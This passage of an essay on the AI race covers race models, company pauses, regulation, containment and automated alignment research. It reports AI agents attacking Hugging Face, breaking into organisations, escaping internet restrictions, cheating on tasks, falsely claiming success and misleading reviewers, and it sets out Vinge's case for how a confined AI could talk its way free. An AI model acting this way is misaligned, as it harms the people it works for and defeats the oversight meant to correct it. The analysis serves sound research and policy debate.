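When both are careful, for example, each gets 0.9 × 70 = 63, because 70 is halfway between 100 and 40. Racing is worth 12 points more than being careful, whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 42 each, although each would get 63 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

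A penalty for racing could solve this. A 15-point penalty would lower the value of racing to 60 or 27, which is less than being careful is worth in either case. It would also help if companies minded less about losing. If each valued its rival's success at 80, being careful would be worth 81 or 60, and racing only 75 or 54.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a similar model for any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e is 1, a team considers a rival's success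 as bad as a disaster. If μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n on average. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens when

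s = μ ÷ (e × n).

If this is more than 1, the team is completely safe. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take no risks. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity between the five cuts the risk to 20 per cent.

### What rivals know about each other

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model. With the same values of μ and e, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

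| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. If all teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

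The result is a better argument against companies advertising their progress when they have no agreement than against agreements that rely on inspectors. Inspectors would reveal how far each side had got, but they would also make it possible to punish cheating, which could do much more good than keeping each side ignorant of the other's progress. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so the model does not account for this benefit.

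People in a laboratory version of the race also took risks to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on whether they were behind and on what their opponent had done earlier. Their general appetite for risk did not explain the pattern. These findings come from exploratory analyses and need replication, but they suggest that cautious people may still race when they are losing.

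A company that is ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. In an informal show of hands held by Daniel Kokotajlo, people expected the leading company to be about three months ahead and to give up about a third of that for safety. This is weak evidence, but the three-month figure is plausible. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Dario Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A third of a three-month lead is one month, which is far too little if making superintelligence safe takes years.

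The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule would slow companies down. The model's "takeoff period" runs from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A rule that set the same pace for all three, chosen for their joint benefit, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. Each company races because it gets all the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger, which its rivals share.

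These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by Kokotajlo's team, and Gan adjusted how much finishing earlier raises a company's chance of winning the prize until the companies raced at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows what could explain such a race, but not that one is happening. Its more useful result is that if one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit disappears.

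### What companies did by themselves

In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge committed Anthropic to being careful even if a rival raced, which is the worst result in the payoff table. Nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge, so Anthropic was free to drop it.

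The summer's pauses followed accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a wider pause for its most capable models and promised to resume training only when it was confident in new safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

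OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by 19 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new model. OpenAI's decision to withhold a model it distrusted matters, but the release date of the next models does not show whether it had fixed the fault.

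Anthropic's latest delay is different because no accident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens already moved, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

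The company did this soon after first selling shares to the public. Investors valued it at $2 trillion on the first day, 19 November, and at about $1.3 trillion by the time Scripps News reported the delay. It deserves some credit for waiting under that kind of pressure. But only Anthropic decides whether to keep waiting, and shareholders will have more reason to complain if rivals use the time to overtake it.

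Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. His proposal includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If a company could otherwise produce a new generation every 90 days, a 14-day wait would reduce its output from about four generations a year to three and a half, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to two. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. The gap between 14 and 90 days is roughly what one would expect from a company that would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to do the same.

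### Appeals and embedded evaluators

In July, employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the American government for help but didn't commit any company to anything. It mainly showed that many of the people developing AI would welcome a common limit. A government can use that support if it decides to act.

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: give outside evaluators inside each company the same kind of access as employees, have industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of AI, and cooperate with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. The essay included one promise that outsiders could check, which was Anthropic's commitment to take the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

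An embedded evaluator with access to OpenAI's records might have noticed the Hugging Face attack before the victim reported it. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. He calls OpenAI's version "somewhat embedded". The promise has changed who can see inside the companies, though less than it seemed to in September, and the evaluators do not yet have the power to stop anything.

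OpenAI has since suggested a way to measure the pace. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that it published figures over time for its basic models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, where lower is better. A speed limit would need some such measure, and companies already calculate this one. But later training or better tools can make a model much more dangerous without changing the basic model's perplexity, so regulators would need other measures too.

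In his second essay, Amodei goes beyond promises and asks Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Regulators could block a dangerous model's training or internal use as well as its release. He still hopes that competition for staff will spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and the companies then take more interest in those practices. This could work for testing or security, which make a company more attractive without necessarily slowing it down much. It is less likely to work for delays, because a rival that copies a delay reduces its own chance of winning.

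### What governments did

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Gan points out that it also does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

Audits may still make development safer at a given speed. In Gan's model, a rule making each racing company devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety research instead of 5 per cent would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the common speed limit cuts the risk to about 4 per cent. The comparison depends on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. If the research were much more productive, the accord's approach would do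 better.

A few days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The next exchange was due by November. Neither measure limits what the two countries build, but the channel might prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks could prepare the way for something like Plan A.

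Talks will be harder if both countries think they are in a race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing makes cooperation on safety research more difficult, leaves less time for alignment and encourages secrecy. Officials may also accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse. This is a reason to start talking before either side is sure of a lead.

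The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit the development and use of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new department to oversee the technology. If it became law, it would bind every American company at once, which no pledge can do, but it would not bind companies in China.

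Its prospects may improve in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, according to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Democratic leaders want to pass some kind of AI law, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each house, so supporters would need many Republicans. Amodei's proposal probably has a better chance than a ban, since at least one leading company wants it.

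### Whether a company should stop alone

In the autumn, Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* attacked the idea that companies should stop without waiting for an agreement. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As Mowshowitz quotes him, Alexander describes it as the view that companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Employees who take it seriously should resign whether or not they work on safety, and countries that do so should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China continues.

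Alexander also wants a global pause, but he doubts it will happen. His fallback, which he calls Plan C, is for the companies that care most about alignment to get ahead, agree on a pause among themselves at the critical moment, and use their lead to make one system safe. He fears that SURA would ruin this fallback, because if the most careful companies stop and their most careful employees resign, people who worry less will build the first superintelligence. He also doubts that SURA would help bring about a global pause.

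Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare for both outcomes and calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks it is plainly wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He argues that resignations draw attention to the danger and that racing uses up valuable time. He is unsure whether modest versions of SURA would hurt Plan C, but expects them to help it on balance. He also disagrees with Alexander's suggestion that most people in AI safety support SURA in its full form.

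The two men also disagree about how well the fallback would work. Alexander gave a better than 90 per cent chance of success to a really good version of it, in which the American government also slows its companies by law. Eli Lifland gave that kind of plan in general a 45 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the plan, who finds it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks the companies would probably carry out even a workable plan badly. If they are right, SURA would do less damage by ruining the fallback, because the fallback would be less likely to work anyway.

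Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that Plan C amounts in practice to what American nationalists want, which is to race ahead because "we" are the good people. He would rather follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. Plan C fails this test badly, since every company that trusts itself more than its rivals would have a reason to speed up. Alexander replied that his first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepts that these companies might fail to agree. If they do, they will have sped up the race without gaining anything.

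A more promising option lies between stopping for good and racing until the last moment. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, say so publicly, and resume if nobody else follows. The company would move its researchers to alignment and to improving its products instead of losing them. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals.

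The payoff table shows why it matters that the pause is conditional. Suppose the rival is racing. A company that stops for good gets 63 if the rival also stops and 30 if it doesn't, compared with 42 for racing. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 36 per cent chance that the rival will follow. With a short pause, the company might lose only 3 points instead of 12 if the rival didn't follow, so a 12.5 per cent chance would be enough. A rival that stopped would still be tempted to start again, so the companies would have to use the pause to agree on penalties.

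Alexander prefers agreements in which a company promises to stop once its rivals do, but Irving doubts that these are easier to get. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. An actual pause is easier for others to interpret.

Irving's proposal also addresses much of Alexander's complaint, because the careful staff stay and the company can return to the race. It works best for a company with a lead. Based on the figures from the show of hands, a leader could pause for a month to see whether anyone followed and still be two months ahead. A company already behind might never make up the lost time, and the experiment suggests it would be the least willing to pause.

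### Whether a pause would backfire

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to a long pause by American companies alone, but a much weaker one to a short delay. Six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is bigger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push far beyond the American models once it caught up. Both men also want tighter controls on chips, which would slow China.

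The objection does not apply to a pause that China joins. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on an international policy. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, suggest that he would not. If so, he disagrees with supporters of a pause mainly about the danger and only partly about China.

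A second worry is that slowing AI concentrates power. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that many competing systems can check one another, and that defenders need wide access to AI to protect their own computers. He thinks the controls that worried experts propose could themselves lead to totalitarian rule. Some kinds of agreement do carry this danger. If the three leading companies agreed to slow down and kept everyone else out, they would be a cartel, even if their aim was safety. Merging rival teams, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend to reduce the risk of disaster, would concentrate power even more.

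Companies could also go slowly without secrecy or a closed club. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Plan A relies on a similar idea. In practice, companies publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals read what they publish, so openness alone would probably not be enough. Openness also makes it easier for criminals to use the companies' discoveries. Naam says he would reconsider his preference for many widely available systems if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. Supporters of a pause already believe one soon could, so here too the dispute is largely about how great the danger is.

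The third objection is that chips keep accumulating during a pause. In Gan's model, installed computing power doubles every six months, however companies use it. If a company halves the share it devotes to research, the takeoff takes 22 months instead of 18. A full one-year pause at the start would leave four times as much computing power when work resumed. Gan's equations imply that the takeoff would then last about 11 months, so the pause would delay its end by only about five months.

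Those five months would still be useful if safety research continued during the pause. On the same assumptions about that research, they would reduce the danger of the last and riskiest steps by about a third. But a faster takeoff would give people less time to notice something going wrong, and a race that restarted with four times as many chips might be very hard to stop again.

The obvious remedy is to limit the chips as well. Sanders has called for a national moratorium on new data centres alongside the pause, according to Common Dreams. This would slow the growth of American computing power, but China could go on building and companies could put their data centres in other countries. It would also hold up medical research and other uses that nobody fears. It would be less disruptive to make companies use most of their computing power for customers, as Kokotajlo's team suggested in August,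 but inspectors would have to make sure that the companies did not quietly switch it back to research.

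## Steering by direction: what is built first and what it aims at

Slowing AI down gives people time, but they still have to decide what to build and what aims to give the systems they build. Those decisions matter even to someone who thinks a slowdown is hopeless, as Vinge did in 1993. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He still thought people could set the starting conditions, and he considered three ways to do so: confining the machine, building rules into it, and making people more intelligent instead.

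### Confinement, rules and cleverer people

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested isolating superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought this impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked up, with only a narrow link to masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spent one minute reading a message, the prisoner would have the equivalent of nearly two years to plan the next one. Sooner or later, he argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free.

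The argument is weaker if people ask the confined machine only for things they can check, such as a proof in Lean, though the machine would then be far less useful. OpenAI's agents escaped in July without thinking a million times faster than their makers, so ordinary flaws in containment may be the more urgent problem.

Vinge expected built-in rules to fail because rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able, and competition would favour the dangerous machines without them. Mark Zuckerberg believes nearly the opposite. According to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*, he argued in September 2026 that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so any company that neglects alignment will fall behind. Both could be right about different rules. Customers will pay for a rule that stops an assistant from deleting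 their files. They have less reason to pay for one that stops it from helping them harm others, and an army might pay to have that rule removed.

Vinge had the most hope for intelligence amplification, using computers to extend human minds. He thought it would be easier than building a separate mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested, for example, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind against teams that included grandmasters. But chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, and the same may happen in other work.

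He had also hoped amplification would be safer, but ended up unsure. Amplification might create what he called "a rather sinister elite". It would also give great power to creatures that evolved to compete, sometimes to the death, while a mind built from nothing might be kinder.

### Changing the order of inventions

People who cannot stop a dangerous invention may still be able to make sure a protective one comes first. In 2002 Nick Bostrom used the name "differential technological development" for this strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

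Suppose that by 2040 the world will have both a cheap way to make deadly germs and vaccines that protect against nearly all of them. Without the vaccines, the germs bring a 2 per cent chance of global catastrophe each year. With them, the chance is 0.1 per cent. If the germs come in 2035 and the vaccines in 2040, the world faces five years at the higher risk and, counting up to 2060, another 20 at the lower one. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

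0.98⁵ × 0.999²⁰ = 0.904 × 0.980 = 0.886,

which leaves a risk of 11.4 per cent. If the vaccines are ready by 2035, all 25 years are at the lower risk, and the total is only 2.5 per cent. Both inventions arrive by 2040 in either case.

Speeding up or delaying both inventions equally hardly changes the risk here. The risk up to 2060 is 11.8 per cent if both come five years earlier and 11.0 per cent if both come five years later. But each year cut from the gap between them lowers the risk by nearly two percentage points. An accelerationist could shorten the gap by funding the vaccines, and someone who wants a pause could shorten it by delaying the germs.

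Vitalik Buterin's version of the strategy is "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He proposed it in November 2023 in "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) applied it to fields including digital security, defence against disease, and tools that help the public work out what is true.

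Buterin adds the condition that protection should not concentrate power. Unchained quotes him complaining that both accelerationists and their opponents had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". D/acc favours air filters in every school over a system that watches every biologist. Both could reduce the risk of a pandemic, but the surveillance would also give its operators power over everyone else.

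Markets will probably supply too few defensive inventions, because a company can't charge for a pandemic it prevented. In a follow-up a year later, Buterin discussed ways to fund such public goods. He also proposed legal liability for AI's developers, deployers and users, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through the hardware, Coinlive reports. These additions suggest he doesn't expect defensive inventions to be enough.

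### When protection can also do harm

Few technologies are purely defensive. A program that finds faults in software helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them. The training method that Paul Christiano helped invent was meant to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell, which drew more investment into the AI race.

This can defeat the strategy. Suppose the research that brings the vaccines forward to 2035 also shows people how to make the germs by 2028. The world would then be unprotected for seven years instead of five, and the risk up to 2060 would rise from 11.4 to 15.3 per cent. Research with some dangerous uses may still be worth speeding up, but only if it narrows the gap between the threat and the protection against it.

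A technology that helps attackers and defenders equally may still leave one side with an advantage. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models. Hindustan Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, an AI manifesto, and curating a tech guru aura* objects that one malicious person could start a pandemic that a million helpful assistants could not stop.

Defenders are better placed in software, where one patch can protect every copy of a program once people install it. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect some 200,000 computers. Vaccines reach people more slowly than patches reach computers, so d/acc looks more promising for cybersecurity than for biology.

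### What the machine should aim at

Such defences would probably not hold for long against a superintelligence with bad aims, so its makers would also have to choose its aims well. The simplest choice is obedience to its operators, which is close to Good's condition that the machine be docile. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg proposed giving every person an agent to direct, arguing that no single answer to what makes the best life is objectively right.

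If the makers of an obedient machine get something else wrong, they can tell it to stop. But obedience does not protect against operators who give bad orders, and the machine may carry out good orders badly. A machine told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might simply remove patients from the list. The makers may also fail to produce real obedience, for example by training a system that follows orders only when someone checks. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something so much smarter and faster. Buterin likewise considers a superintelligence that submits to humans "an incredibly unstable balance", according to ForkLog.

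A machine with fixed human values of its own could refuse a dictator's orders, but it would also preserve its designers' moral mistakes. Most governments in 1800 would have chosen values that denied women the vote, and many would have allowed slavery. A powerful machine that enforced those values would have resisted reform ever since. Omitting a value could be as bad. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a future that kept every human value except the dislike of boredom, in which minds might repeat one perfect experience forever.

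In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed a way to avoid making people's present opinions permanent, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He gave the example of a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but who would want box B if he knew the diamond was there. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

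Under this aim, a machine built in 1800 might have worked against slavery. But its designers would have to decide whose wishes to count and how to extend them, and small differences in method could lead to very different results. Even when extended, people's wishes might never have much in common. Mistakes would be hard to detect. If the machine forbade something that nearly everyone enjoyed, people could not tell whether it was wiser than they were or had gone wrong. Yudkowsky himself later described this as an aim for makers who trust their ability to align a superintelligence with a very complicated target.

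Others want the machine to keep options open while people deliberate, by preventing catastrophes and irreversible decisions and otherwise leaving people alone. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord recommends that humanity first make itself safe and then take as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to decide what future it wants.

Its designers would not have to know what is good, but they would have to define "irreversible". Every birth, death and published idea is irreversible. A definition that was too broad might lead the machine to block a cure for ageing while people died waiting for it, and one that was too narrow could let a small group entrench itself through steps that each looked reversible. The machine might also influence the deliberation, since it would supply much of people's information.

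An aim that people can correct may be the better choice even if its best outcome is worth less. Suppose extrapolated volition is worth 100 if the makers get it right and nothing if they don't. Keeping options open is worth 80 if they get it right, and if they don't, people have an even chance of fixing the mistake and still getting the 80. If the makers have an even chance of getting either aim right, extrapolated volition is worth 50 on average and keeping options open is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 60. Extrapolated volition is probably also harder to get right, which widens the difference.

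### Putting AI to work on safety

Nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence any of these aims reliably. Many researchers hope AI will help find a way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical plan. Developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents have no hidden aims. Each generation then helps show that the next one is safe. Once the agents are better than people at every relevant task, they take over most of the research.

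AI could also improve forecasts. It might estimate the risk under a hundred versions of a treaty, including many that no ministry has the staff to study. People could check its forecasts of events that happen within months, but even if those were accurate, its forecasts of something as unusual as an intelligence explosion might not be.

Two governments could let a machine inspect their secret data centres, report only whether each was keeping an agreement, and then erase the data it had collected. That might make inspections acceptable to governments that fear spying, but both would have to trust the same machine.

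There is modest evidence that AI can mediate. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, British volunteers discussing political questions preferred an AI's statements of their common ground to human mediators' statements 56 per cent of the time. Rival governments have much stronger reasons than these volunteers to mislead each other.

### A test of automated alignment researchers

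The best evidence on the research plan comes from a study published in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to retrain small AI models. The agents worked on ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
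| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
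| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents shared their results. The rules forbade them from using test questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

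A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes half the gap on each of two tests scores 50 per cent overall, while one that closes 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on the other scores 30 per cent.

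On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so the agents' ability to try many more ideas is a real advantage.

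Another experiment came closer to the plan for successive generations. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, so the reviewer might have shared the researchers' blind spots.

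The method works only for failures that someone already knows how to measure. The study did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where success is easier to measure.

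### Whether doubtful systems can vouch for their successors

A system with hidden aims could sabotage the research, but Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail even without sabotage. Someone has to judge how much a test shows about situations too dangerous to test, and people are often bad at this. Training rewards agents for research that human reviewers approve, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

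Combining the evidence is also difficult because tests can share blind spots. Suppose each of three tests misses one dangerous system in ten. If their errors are independent, only one dangerous system in 1,000 will pass all three, but if they all miss the same systems, one in ten will. Tests designed by copies of the same AI are more likely to share blind spots.

Errors can also accumulate when each generation assesses the next. If each assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right when all the earlier ones were right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

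Science usually corrects its mistakes through later experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory undermined it. That mistake did not endanger anyone, but a company that wrongly believed a superintelligence was safe might release it before anyone found the error.

Today's models give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of its answers.

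These objections do not undermine most of the August results, because that study used failures that tests could measure. The two papers support having agents search for training methods while people choose the tests and decide whether those tests are sufficient. People would then be the slowest part of the process, so a company in a race would be tempted to leave them out.

### Computing power for people or for self-improvement

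Developers can also change direction by changing what they use their computers for. Asianet Newsable reports that Zuckerberg says Meta already follows his advice to other companies by committing the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people instead of recursive self-improvement. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, proposes 75 per cent, which the evaluators inside the companies would verify. It cites an unsourced estimate that leading developers now use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to run their models for users.

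It also urges President Trump to direct a government research programme to cure cancer before his term ends, but drug trials take so long that a cure by then is unlikely.

A percentage also gives only temporary protection if computing power keeps growing. Suppose a company has 100 units and uses 60 for research. Under the 75 per cent rule, it could use only 25. If its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan's model assumes, research would be back to 60 units in less than eight months. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, points out that Zuckerberg's answer to scarce computing power is to build enough for both purposes. A limit on the number of units would last longer than a limit on the share.

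Inspectors would also need a strict definition of serving people. A company that runs thousands of AI agents to design its next model is not serving the public, and its customers might be working on recursive self-improvement as well.

Goodman objects that companies would still decide who gets computing power. She wants them to publish whom they allocate it to, including themselves, and suggests reserving some for non-profits, schools and local governments. Publication would make Zuckerberg's promise easier to check. He has a commercial interest in the rule he proposes, because Meta already serves billions of users and has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in building models, as Chan and Ortutay note. The rule could still be useful.

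The rule would have to treat safety research separately. Experiments like those of Chen and colleagues do not serve customers, so they would draw on the same 25 units as work on stronger models. A company worried about its rivals might cut the safety experiments first.

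## How long humans can steer, and whether they should hand over control

A limit on computing power is useful only while people can enforce it. To be fully in charge of AI systems, people must be able to understand what the systems are doing, stop them, and undo what they have done. People could lose these abilities at different times, and the last chance to keep one of them may pass before anything visibly changes.

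### Understanding, stopping and reversing

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive American share prices down by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes. A Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, prices soon recovered, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. Although nobody understood at the time what the programs were doing, people could still stop them and undo much of the harm.

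The abilities can also fail in another order. When DeepSeek let anyone download its R1 model, it knew what it was doing and could have stopped offering the file the next day, but it could not have recalled the copies. A country that ran its hospitals, payments and power grid with AI might be unable to stop for a different reason. Its government could legally and technically switch the AI off, but would not dare to because too many people would die.

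A point of no return can come well before any of this shows. A loaded supertanker at full speed needs several kilometres to stop, so a collision may be unavoidable while the ship is undamaged and the captain still has the wheel. Suppose AI systems will be able to resist a shutdown in 18 months, and governments need 12 months to prepare one that would work. Governments then have to start within six months. If they start after nine, they will still have full authority over the AI systems for another nine months, but the shutdown will be ready three months too late.

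Paul Christiano fears a delay of this kind. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano expects companies that move quickly will probably lose control of their systems, and doubts that their risk assessments would reveal this in time. He also thinks that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be painful, partly because the companies' security is weak and someone might steal a dangerous system that a company held back. In lectures published with an introduction in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he therefore proposes slowing down now, so that companies and governments can build the security and oversight they would need to stop later.

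### How much time is left

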